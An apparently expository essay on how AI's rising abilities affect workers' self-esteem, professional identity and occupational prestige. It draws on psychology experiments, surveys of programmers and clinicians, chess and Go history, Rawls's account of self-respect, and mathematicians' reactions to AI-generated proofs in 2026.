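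But r is close to 1, because reasoning workers often prize exactly the abilities that AI now has, especially the workers in Jacobs's survey who valued purpose and learning above pay. The lead can also be very large. With c at 0.1 and r at 0.9, a lead of 10 lowers the analyst's self-esteem by only 0.8, but a lead of 80 lowers it by 6.4, as much as the sister's literary prize did. This assumes that closeness stays the same as the lead grows, which Festinger would have doubted. On the other hand, unlike a forklift, AI works in the same document as the analyst, writes in the first person and answers questions that colleagues used to bring to her.

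People's reactions also depend on whether they share in the AI's success. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how people react when AI raises a colleague's performance, cites Tesser's point that a high performer can reflect well on people whose interests are tied to the performer's, but threatens people who compete with them. If the analyst commissioned a good AI memo, she may feel that it is partly her own success, but she probably won't if the fund is deciding whether to keep her.

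### A robot or a person as replacement

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) compared how people react to being replaced at work by robots and by other people. The research consisted of 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

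In the basic design described in Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge the choice as outsiders and others to imagine that their own job was at stake. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the outsiders preferred the firm to hire other humans, but only 40% preferred a human successor when the job was their own. Big Think gives similar figures, 62% and 37%, for a sample of 300 people.

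The researchers found the same reversal when they asked participants how sad, angry or frustrated they would feel, and again among people who had recently lost their jobs. In a separate survey of 296 manufacturing workers, a third expected technology to replace them soon, and they too preferred a robot to a human successor.

Participants saw being replaced by a robot as less of a threat to their self-worth than being replaced by a person, but more of a threat to their economic future. Losing a job to a person suggests that the firm found somebody better, whereas losing it to a robot may suggest only that the robot is cheaper. A displaced worker can hope to catch up with a person, but Puntoni told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that people realise their disadvantage against robots may be permanent, which makes their skills obsolete. When participants thought about their own job,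 the threat to self-worth mattered more to them than the economic threat, so most chose to be replaced by a robot.

In one variation, a human successor who relied on technology such as AI also threatened self-worth less than an ordinary human successor did. This situation is now common in offices. An analyst who loses her post to a younger colleague with a better AI system can tell herself that she lost because of the system.

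This is good evidence that c is lower for machines than for people. It is weaker evidence of how much being replaced by a machine hurts, because participants were choosing between two ways of losing a job. Fuchs suggested that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem. That goes somewhat beyond the data, since losing a job to a robot can still hurt self-esteem, even if it hurts less than losing it to a person. The participants also had the machines of 2019 in mind, and few can have imagined being replaced by one that could discuss the accounts with their boss.

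### Newer experiments on comparison

Losing to a machine can lower self-esteem even when nothing is at stake. *Who's Better?* (Yaar and Erel, 2025) describes an experiment in which 66 students counted symbols on ten cardboard cubes in a courtyard-like space while a robotic dog moved from cube to cube, apparently looking for different symbols. The dog finished before a third of the students, at the same time as another third, and after the rest. The students who finished after the dog reported lower self-esteem and less belief in their own capabilities than the others, and they counted less accurately.

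Counting symbols is hardly central to anybody's self-image, so Tesser's model predicts almost no effect here. Perhaps the students felt worse because the task was so easy. The groups were small. The students also answered immediately afterwards, so the feeling may have been brief. The experiment included no human rival. Losing to a dog-shaped robot may well hurt, though perhaps less than losing to a classmate, in which case these results and those of Granulo and colleagues are both right.

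People may even become more confident after seeing work by generative AI, which produces text and images. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people a piece of work, told half that AI had made it and the other half that another survey participant had, and asked how confident they were that they could do better. Their experiments ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and included 6,801 people in total. The table gives average confidence on a seven-point scale.

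| Work shown | Confidence if "AI" made it | Confidence if a "human" made it |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Short story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

The poem was actually by Robert Frost. People seem to have compared themselves more with AI's poor reputation as a poet than with the poem itself. The extra confidence affected what they did. After reading a story labelled as AI's, 23.5% offered to write one of their own, against 14.5% of those who read the same story labelled as a human's. In the cartoon experiment, participants who had seen a caption labelled as AI's rated their own captions as funnier, but three judges who didn't know which group had written which captions found no difference.

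The last row matters most for reasoning workers, because an investment memo is more like the factual paragraph about rain than like Frost's poetry. Participants thought AI and humans were about equally good at factual writing, and the AI label made no difference to their confidence. Reich and Teeny also found that describing AI as more authentic or emotionally deeper lowered people's confidence in their own creative ability, so the confidence people gain from comparing themselves with AI depends on its poor reputation and could disappear if that reputation improves. They did not test work at which participants believed AI was clearly better, which is the situation many professionals face at the end of 2026.

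People may also be less willing to admit that a machine has outperformed them than that another person has. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) had participants write dating advice and read ChatGPT's advice on the same problem. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally, at 5.47 for their own and 5.60 for ChatGPT's. In another experiment, participants who believed a person had written ChatGPT's advice rated it clearly better than their own, at 6.01 against 5.34.

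This defence was imperfect, since people who read ChatGPT's advice before writing their own rated their own as less authentic (6.18) than people who wrote first did (6.45). The effect was modest and disappeared when the advice they read was attributed to a human. The lower authenticity rating is a little surprising, because authenticity was the one quality on which participants thought they were well ahead of the machine.

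The effect also seems to depend on whether the AI is a tool or a rival. In *The New Social Image* (2026), 50 people watched videos of an AI assistant in a workplace and imagined working with it. When the assistant mostly waited for requests, making it more competent raised people's belief in their own abilities from 4.55 to 5.79. When an equally competent assistant acted on its own initiative, the figure was 4.21. These are imagined reactions from a small sample, but they fit Tesser's account, in which people share in the success of something that works for them but suffer when the successful thing takes over.

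The same comparison can also produce both reactions in one person. In *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious about AI replacing them, and also more motivated to learn to use it. More anxious students tended to see less value in their profession, while more motivated students tended to see more. The link between comparison and anxiety was stronger among students who saw AI as an obstacle. A single survey cannot establish cause, and anxious students may simply compare themselves with AI more often.

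### Changing what counts

Tesser's model suggests that people can also protect their self-esteem by deciding that the activity was never important. Santoro and Monin tested whether people do this on behalf of the whole species. They listed 20 human attributes, which Simmons (2023) reproduces in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. Humans share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much wider gap between humans and AI on the second ten.

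In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all, showed the same effect, and merely mentioning AI's progress was enough to cause it.

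Santoro and Monin found that people valued love and morality more but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not value logic and language less. This counts against the idea that people protect themselves by dismissing whatever machines are good at. A person who still regards logic as central can still feel bad about being outperformed at it. The change may also affect status, because if warmth gains prestige and analysis does not, lawyers lose status relative to nurses even though nobody thinks less of law. The researchers collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such systems every day still react this way.

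AI is also starting to show social and emotional skills. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show these skills, people attribute a humanlike mind to them, then judge actual people, including employees, as less human and treat them worse. If so, seeing warmth as the special human quality protects people's self-esteem only as long as machines seem cold.

Other people protect themselves by thinking less of the machine. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined that they had just played in a poker tournament and had done either as well as or worse than a human or AI opponent. Participants were generally more willing to work with the AI than with the human on an unrelated task. But those who had lost to the AI trusted it less and even rated it as less competent, although it had just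 outplayed them. A professional who reacts like this may override a good system because it outperformed them.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Experiments last minutes, whereas chess players have lived with superior machines for decades. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Humans no longer have any real chance in either game. The best chess programs are probably at least 700 rating points ahead of the best humans. A player 700 points behind should score 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 0.017, points per game, which is equivalent to drawing three or four games in a hundred and losing the rest.

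People kept playing chess after machines surpassed the best human players. Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, though many accounts are inactive, and lockdowns, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* explain much of the growth. Champions also kept their prestige. Magnus Carlsen won the world title in 2013, when a phone could already play at grandmaster level, and became better known than most champions before him. Go had no similar boom, though in Japan it had been losing players for decades before AlphaGo.

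Human play has also improved. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players chose better moves and tried more new ones after AlphaGo. In chess, Carlsen has credited the games of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, with changing his style.

The players who lost the famous matches gave less cheerful accounts. Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is, but that losing to "a $10 million alarm clock" had not made him feel any better. He was using Tesser's distancing, but admitted that it failed. Lee retired in 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing. He had also been in a long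 dispute with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

Festinger's theory helps explain why champions suffered more than club players. A club player already knew that thousands of people could beat him, so one more superior opponent changed little. Kasparov was the top-ranked player in the world when Deep Blue beat him. Lee was no longer ranked first in 2016, but very few people could expect to beat him. Both men had built their lives around being that good. The same may be true of some of the mathematicians who found 2026 so distressing. Most professionals are not the best in the world at anything, but they may still react like champions if they are the best their colleagues can easily consult. Of the people her committee could easily ask, the analyst was the best at valuing companies, and AI has taken that position from her.

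### Why work is harder to protect than a game

Chess tournaments sell a contest between people. Few spectators watch programs play each other, although the programs play better chess and are available at any time. Organisers therefore ban computer help, search players for phones and punish those who cheat. Everyone involved has a reason to support the ban, because without it the tournament would no longer have a human contest to sell.

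A client who wants to know whether a contract is valid pays for a correct answer. If one law firm bans AI to preserve its lawyers' pride and another uses it to answer faster and more accurately, the client goes to the second. As with chess, people may want a human priest at a funeral or a human pianist on stage, but most reasoning work is different because the client never sees it being done.

Chess also suggests what can happen when competitors are allowed to use machines. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, a leading grandmaster, in a match in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier, without computers, he had beaten Topalov 4–0. Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, now allows computer help. Nearly all its games at the highest level end in draws, and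 few chess fans could name its world champion.

Games also have the advantage that their makers can adjust the opponent, whereas no client would pay for an AI accountant that sometimes did worse work on purpose. In an online team game, beating AI opponents made players more confident, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). The AI opponents were easier to beat than humans but played enough like humans that players took winning as a sign of progress.

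### Rawls on self-respect

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) includes managing AI's "philosophical disruptions" among the ten. One of these disruptions concerns whether people still have good reason to think well of themselves when machines do their work better. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers a hopeful answer, although he was not writing about machines.

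Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life. He did not distinguish it from self-esteem. It consists of a person's conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out and their confidence in their ability to do so. To sustain it, people need activities that use their trained abilities in fairly complex ways, and they need people they respect to appreciate what they do. Rawls thought people enjoy complex activities more than simple ones. For example, he said that people who can play both chess and draughts usually prefer chess.

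In Rawls's just society, everyone has the same basic rights, and each person belongs to at least one group that values what they do. Nobody has to be the best for either condition to hold. These groups do not compare themselves much with one another, and a village choir can be proud of its concert even though better choirs exist. AI does not take away equal rights or the freedom to form a choir, so it need not damage anyone's self-respect.

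Chess clubs support this argument, but offices are a harder test. Non-comparing groups protect people partly because the better performers are somewhere else. An accountant could be the most trusted in her town even if London had better ones. But an AI system is available in every town, and her clients have it on their phones. The experiments suggest that this may bother her less than the arrival of a better human accountant would. But her clients can still leave, and she then loses the appreciation that Rawls's second condition requires, however she feels about machines.

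Rawls later gave work a larger place. In an introduction to *Political Liberalism* written in the 1990s, he argued that citizens who lack the opportunity for meaningful work lose self-respect, and that society should act as an employer of last resort. That would guarantee the accountant a job, but not that her colleagues find her work useful. If everyone knows that an AI system could do it better in a minute, their praise may mean little to her. Rawls's argument therefore works well for people's standing as citizens and for what they do in their free time, but it applies to work only if people contribute something there that others have a real reason to value.

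### The achievement gap

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe achievement gaps, in which a machine helps to produce something good and no person clearly deserves the credit. These are the reverse of the responsibility gaps that other philosophers had worried about, in which an autonomous machine causes harm and no person is clearly to blame. Danaher and Nyholm regard achievement as a key part of what makes work meaningful, so achievement gaps could make work less meaningful even for people who keep their jobs.

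Roughly, in their account, a person achieves more when the product is more valuable, more of it is due to her, and it took her more effort. The analyst's memos are now more valuable than ever, but very little of them is due to her and they take her very little effort. This would explain why she might feel worse with every compliment.

People have always used tools and still taken credit for the results, and they can do the same with AI when it leaves them something difficult to do that affects the result. A statistician who uses a computer still has to choose the right analysis, which is the hard part. A film director gets praise without operating the camera because he or she makes hundreds of decisions that change the film. The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who only approves what the AI produces.

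Suppose instead that the analyst ignores the AI and writes a memo herself, so that all the effort and work are hers again. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that competently carrying a difficult process through to its product is enough for an achievement, even if the product has no value of its own. On that view the memo counts, as does climbing a mountain that has a cable car. If the product's value also matters, as Danaher and Nyholm think, it counts against her that she spent three weeks producing what the AI could have given the fund in a morning. This is harder for her to accept than for a climber, who climbs for the sake of climbing, because she was writing memos so that pensioners would have more money.

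Self-esteem also does not always depend on achievement. Reich and Teeny's participants felt funnier without being funnier, so some people may work in an achievement gap and never notice it. Others may notice and not mind, particularly those who work mainly for the pay. For the analyst, who does mind, much depends on her review of the AI's drafts. If she finds an error that would have cost the fund money, and finding it took skill, she has achieved something by any definition, but she can do this only if she is able to judge the draft.

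## Professional identity and the respect others give

Average members of a prestigious profession gain a lot from its prestige, because clients would defer to some of them less if they could judge each one separately. But this also makes their standing depend on the profession's, so if AI weakens the profession, they can lose others' respect even if they work as well as ever and never compare themselves with a machine.

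### How a profession secures its standing

Professions get their standing from long training, exclusive control over a kind of problem, skill that outsiders can see, and public trust. Training limits the number of members and shows that each could complete it. Exclusive control keeps competitors out. Visible skill, such as a barrister's cross-examination, gives people a reason to think the training worked. Trust lets clients hand over problems whose solutions they can't check.

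In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott used "jurisdiction" to mean a profession's exclusive control over a kind of problem, such as medicine's control over disease. In Abbott's account, a professional classifies the client's problem, infers what to do about it, and then does it. Inference protects the jurisdiction. If it becomes routine, outsiders can learn it or a firm can write it into a manual, but if it becomes too mysterious, the public starts to doubt that the profession knows anything.

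Professions defend their jurisdictions in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and can win in one while losing in another. A statute may reserve a task for doctors while experienced nurses do it every night because no doctor is free. The pension fund's analyst keeps her jurisdiction under the fund's rules, but she loses part of it in the workplace whenever a committee member takes a question to the AI system instead of her.

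### What weakens while everyone keeps their job

*Algorithmic anxiety*, a study of online posts about AI and work, quotes a designer whose team spent a few days on a client's branding. Their boss then generated a logo and a mood board (a collage that sets a visual style) with AI, showed them to the client, and told the team they should have used AI from the start. The designer thought the result was poor, but the boss said the client loved it. The boss dismissed no one, but he showed the team that he could present a logo without them. Nobody can verify an anonymous post, and popular posts are probably not typical.

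AI may weaken professionals' ability to show their skill even more than it weakens their jurisdiction. Suppose half the analysts at a fund are very good and the rest are mediocre. Before AI, the very good analysts write a convincing memo 90% of the time and the mediocre ones do so 30% of the time. When a committee member reads a convincing memo, the chance that its writer is very good is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Now suppose that with AI drafts, the very good analysts write a convincing memo 95% of the time and the mediocre ones 90%. The chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, which is barely better than a guess. The very good analysts are as good as before, but the committee can hardly identify them from their memos.

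Long training loses its value more slowly, because licensing rules still require it. But clients may be less impressed by ten years of study if they can get a similar answer without it. Public trust may last longest, since it depends partly on accountability as well as skill. A client can sue an accountant or complain to her professional body, and the accountant can lose her licence.

Radiologists have been defending their role against AI for longer than most professionals. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that society could stop training them within five years. As *R-AI-diographers* points out, they were still in high demand in October 2024, and training was expanding. Lombi and Rossero, in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*, found that AI generally left radiologists free to make their own decisions but threatened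 their authority as experts.

The radiologists responded to AI by arguing that their expertise goes well beyond interpreting images, which machines do accurately, and by seeking to become experts in AI tools to distinguish themselves from other clinicians. Avnoon and Oliver (2023), in *Nothing new under the sun*, likewise describe radiology as a powerful speciality working to keep its jurisdiction while adopting AI. Both responses have drawbacks. Radiologists who play down image reading are playing down the skill that outsiders most associate with them, and expertise in AI tools brings prestige only while the tools are hard to use.

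### Programmers who no longer write the code

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a paper in Current Directions in Psychological Science, proposes a functional-identity framework for predicting when AI will threaten people's sense of who they are at work. The threat depends largely on whether AI complements a worker's tasks, replaces them or creates new ones. It also depends on how AI changes relations between colleagues, how the employer introduces the technology, and whether other people still affirm the worker's role.

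A study of a Danish software company fits this framework well. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 of the company's 1,200 employees for about 50 minutes each, a year after it began promoting AI. They sorted the complaints into five kinds. One was "craft identity disruption", which people experience when AI takes over the activity that made them feel like members of their occupation. The table shows how many people in each role voiced three of the five kinds of complaint.

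| Role | Interviewed | Craft identity disruption | Loss of meaning and satisfaction | Distress about an uncertain future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Software architects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Testing staff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

AI replaced the engineers' central task. One said writing code was "sort of who I was", and that he was now someone who prompts an AI and reads the result. Another had been proud of small mechanical skills, such as using keyboard shortcuts and finding his way around a large body of code, and felt these no longer mattered much. AI was more of a complement for the testers, whose craft had always been finding faults in other people's work.

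One architect called himself "just a prompt monkey" and complained that AI was taking away the fun parts. But he was also delighted that he could build prototypes without waiting for a programmer, as if he suddenly had a developer in his "back pocket".

The company also gave staff a new way to rank one another, a five-level scale of AI use that ran from novice to running AI agents, and encouraged them to climb it. A head of business proudly mentioned a developer who hadn't written a line of code in a month. Engineers who had earned their colleagues' respect by writing good code could now gain status at the company by leaving the coding to AI.

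The interviews do not show that all programmers feel this way. Even if the company had picked the ten engineers at random, ten out of ten would be compatible with a true share as low as about 70%. They were volunteers whom the head of the AI programme had helped to recruit. All of them used AI to some extent, although the company had missed its target of getting half its engineers to adopt it. Nineteen of the 21 interviewees had worked in software for at least ten years, so the study provides little evidence about newcomers who never practised their craft without AI. The interviewers also asked directly about feelings. Alami and colleagues say that their counts do not support statistical comparisons between roles.

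### Medical staff who feared becoming "AI babysitters"

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of staff who treat cancer with radiation in a North American hospital system with five sites. An AI system had begun to draft treatment plans, which specify how to direct the dose at a tumour while sparing healthy organs. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who prepare the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observation sessions in which staff thought aloud while using the system.

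In a study by Ehsan and colleagues, planning became 15% faster with an AI system, which staff at first called a teammate or an assistant. Later, one oncologist feared that they would become "AI babysitters", and another said "button-pushers". A physicist suspected that administrators would start to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI". According to the study, these people expected to keep their jobs but find them less fulfilling, partly because they feared losing their skills. The physicist was also worried about losing other people's respect, though management did not treat clinicians that way during the study.

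The researchers also made human skill visible again by adding a display that showed which colleagues had handled similar cases, what they had decided and why. One physicist enjoyed watching peers fix the AI's mistakes and found it reassuring to be "still needed". Another participant had used the records as evidence when administrators questioned whether each shift needed two physicists. An organisation can therefore reveal some of the human skill that AI hides, provided that its staff still correct the system and somebody records their corrections.

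One person used the phrase "AI babysitters", and Ehsan and colleagues do not report how many of the 42 shared the fear. Some remarks came from group discussions, where one person's striking phrase can influence what others say next. Readers could not reliably count the complaints themselves, because the paper quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14 although its list stops at 12. Long interviews are a good way to find out what bothers people and why, but researchers need a survey of a representative sample to learn how many people it bothers.

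### Fear for status and fear for the job

A larger survey measured several of these worries separately. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,257 employees of one organisation. The employees rated how threatening they found each possible effect of AI, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Job level | Less control over work | Loss of skills and expertise | Loss of status and position |
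|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2.37 | 2.76 | 2.31 |
| Consultant | 2.28 | 2.74 | 2.27 |
| Manager | 2.24 | 2.64 | 2.13 |
| Director | 2.10 | 2.47 | 1.84 |

At every level, people worried more about their skills than about their status, and every average was below the midpoint of 3. Directors had the most status but worried least about losing it, perhaps because directing people seems safer than analysis. But job level explained only about 2% of the variation, so many directors worried more than many analysts. Employees may also play down their fears in a survey about their own workplace.

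The survey did not ask about dismissal, and "position" could mean either a person's rank or their job. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Work*, separated rank from job more clearly in an experiment with 62 Chinese university students. Each student was asked to imagine working in the occupation they were most likely to enter. The experiment varied the chance of a layoff within a year, the size of the department, and the student's rank and ability.

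When the chance of a layoff rose from 5% to 50%, students' perceived threat rose by 1.63 points on a seven-point scale, but the status they gave the job did not change significantly. High rank raised the job's status by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale, and high ability raised it by 1.00.

### Occupations that share their work with AI

The same students then rated ten occupations, plus their own chosen occupation, with AI involvement of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. Five of the ten were non-routine, such as lawyer, financial analyst and schoolteacher, and five were routine, such as bank teller and mail sorter. Without AI, the non-routine occupations scored about 2.5 points higher for status on the ten-point scale.

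The status of non-routine occupations fell significantly when AI involvement reached 50%, and again at 75%. The result at 25% is unclear, because Liu and colleagues found no significant change in their main model but a fall in their follow-up comparisons. Routine occupations kept their status until AI involvement was higher. The changes were modest, at around 15%, and non-routine occupations still ranked higher overall.

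Students' ratings of required education and pay rose with a little AI involvement and fell with a lot. At 50% involvement, they thought the non-routine occupations would require more education than before and pay about the same, yet rated their status lower. This is surprising because education and pay usually predict prestige well. In a 1961 analysis of 45 American occupations, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan found that the two together accounted for about 83% of the differences in prestige. Perhaps the students also gave people credit for doing the difficult part themselves.

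The method could also explain some of the gap. Students rated education and pay as a percentage change from the version without AI, but gave each occupation a new score for status. They were also imagining these jobs, and more than half expected to become teachers.

### How people judge a colleague who uses AI

People can lose respect for using AI even if their occupation keeps its standing. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way. Their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), compared AI users with people who had help from another source or no help. Observers rated the AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent.

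The penalty appears even when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed the same code to 1,026 engineers. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found that people also paid workers, including real gig workers, less if those workers had used AI.

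People who expect this penalty may use AI less than they should. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. A human evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. The workers followed fewer recommendations and did worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), some of these workers each ranked 20 real profiles of other workers and earned more for correctly predicting who would do best in a second job. A worker whose accuracy was 10 percentage points lower could still rank higher if they had relied less on AI. This need not be prejudice, because accurate work done with AI is weaker evidence of a person's own ability, as with the memos.

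Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the penalty Reif and colleagues found disappears when evaluators often use AI themselves, and shrinks when AI clearly suits the task. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), professional programmers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code, showed no detectable bias against code whose author disclosed using AI, but the author's seniority did bias their reviews. The disclosure named a human author and described AI as a tool, so reviewers might judge code written almost entirely by an agent differently.

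Employers can influence the penalty too. In a survey of nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers, Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* found that colleagues who disclosed using AI were 24 percentage points less likely to be recommended for a project. In companies that celebrated AI, the impression that such colleagues were lazy almost vanished. Atlassian sells workplace software and has an interest in the subject.

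*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) calls negative views of colleagues who use AI "fairly established". That is reasonable for workplaces where only some people use it, but the results from programmers suggest the penalty fades as use becomes universal. Colleagues then have more reason to compare results. *Inspired or entitled?* reports an experiment with 240 employees and a field study of 360 pairs of employees and supervisors. It found that when a colleague got impressive results with AI, people whose own work depended on that colleague tended to ask how it was done. People who worked separately were more likely to feel they deserved the same rewards, and their own performance suffered.

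### Less drudgery and more judgement

Many people expect AI to raise the standing of professionals by removing drudgery and leaving them the work that requires judgement. In *Deep Medicine* (2019), the cardiologist Eric Topol hoped that AI would give doctors back the time to listen to patients. On this view, doctors would lose no respect by giving up clerical tasks such as typing, because people never respected them for those tasks.

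Some workers enjoy their jobs more with AI. In a 2022 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, about three in five AI users in finance and manufacturing said that AI had made their work more enjoyable. The survey predates ChatGPT, so few of them can have used AI that did the central part of their job. More recently, a test engineer at the Danish company told Alami and colleagues that AI helped her find gaps in her tests and that she really liked working with it. Another engineer there said AI had removed the stress of starting a task he had no idea how to do, though he then worried whether he could stand behind the result.

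People disagree about what counts as drudgery. An executive might consider navigating a large body of code a chore to automate early, but it was one of the things an engineer at the company had most enjoyed being good at. A dosimetrist in Ehsan and colleagues' study wanted developers to start by automating the work that drains people and leave the parts they value.

Another difficulty is who decides how to use the time AI saves. Topol recognised that hospitals could use it to get more work out of clinicians, and he called on doctors to resist. *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2025) replies that AI is likely to demoralise and fragment the profession just when it needs the confidence to resist. This is a prediction, but clinicians do face pressure to produce more. An administrator in Ehsan and colleagues' study said the board wanted a 20% increase in productivity while clinicians wanted quality.

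The optimistic view is most convincing where the judgement left to people is difficult, visible to colleagues and able to change the result. Finding a serious fault in AI-written code meets all three conditions, but the analyst's forty signatures do not, however good her judgement is.

### Whether prestige will move to care and manual work

If AI makes analysis abundant, people may come to admire what remains scarce, such as a nurse's patience or a plumber's ability to fix a leak in an awkward space. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, people who read about AI placed more value on love and morality, which gives this idea some support. But people can value a quality without giving prestige to the occupations that require it. Nurses have ranked first in Gallup's American poll on honesty and ethics in almost every year since 1999, yet doctors still have more prestige.

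Liu and colleagues' ratings could not have shown a shift in status towards care or manual work, because all ten of their standard occupations were cognitive. A fall in the status of lawyers would narrow the gap with nurses, but a fall of 15% might still leave lawyers ranked higher. To test for a shift properly, researchers would need to ask similar samples of the public to rate the same wide range of occupations before and after AI took over much of the reasoning work.

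Past surveys suggest that any change in occupational prestige would be slow. When American researchers repeated a 1947 prestige survey in 1963, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, although incomes and technology had changed considerably. Changes in pay could eventually speed this up. In Duncan's formula, an occupation gains about 6 points of prestige, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, when the share of its members with high incomes rises by 10 percentage points. If plumbers start to earn more than lawyers, their prestige will probably rise, even among people who have never thought about what makes humans special. Care workers' pay is harder to raise, because many of the people who need them can't afford to pay more.

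## Mathematics in 2026: a profession whose main output became plentiful

A profession's public prestige may take decades to change, but its members can change how they rank one another much faster. Mathematicians began to do so in 2026, when AI systems started producing hundreds of proofs.

### What a proof used to show

A proof is an argument showing that a mathematical statement must be true. Before 2026, proofs of hard statements were scarce, and mathematicians gave most of their rewards to the people who found them. A student earned a doctorate by proving something new, then published more proofs to get a temporary research post (a postdoc) and eventually a permanent one. A spectacular proof could win a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in the subject. Mint's *Zero-sum game?* likens papers to a currency that buys credibility.

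Many mathematicians say the real aim of mathematics was always understanding. In a letter of September 2026, 25 leading mathematicians called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. Nobody can count insights, but solved problems were a good proxy while people found all the proofs, because a person could rarely prove a difficult theorem without understanding much of the mathematics around it. A hiring committee could therefore learn something about a candidate from a theorem even if only one of its members could follow it.

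AI has weakened this evidence just as it weakened the evidence from the analyst's memos. The loss is worse for a young mathematician, who may have little except proofs to show an employer.

### From May to November

Early in 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried school student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea, according to The Indian Express's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

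In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems.

A research version of Claude also attempted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It failed, although Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes progress on a related question. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself is no closer to being solved.

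An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, followed in September. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis.

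That proof is about 250,000 pages long, according to Nautilus. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and Anthropic notes that even that proof required months of painstaking work. Someone who read 50 pages of the new proof every day would need nearly 14 years to finish.

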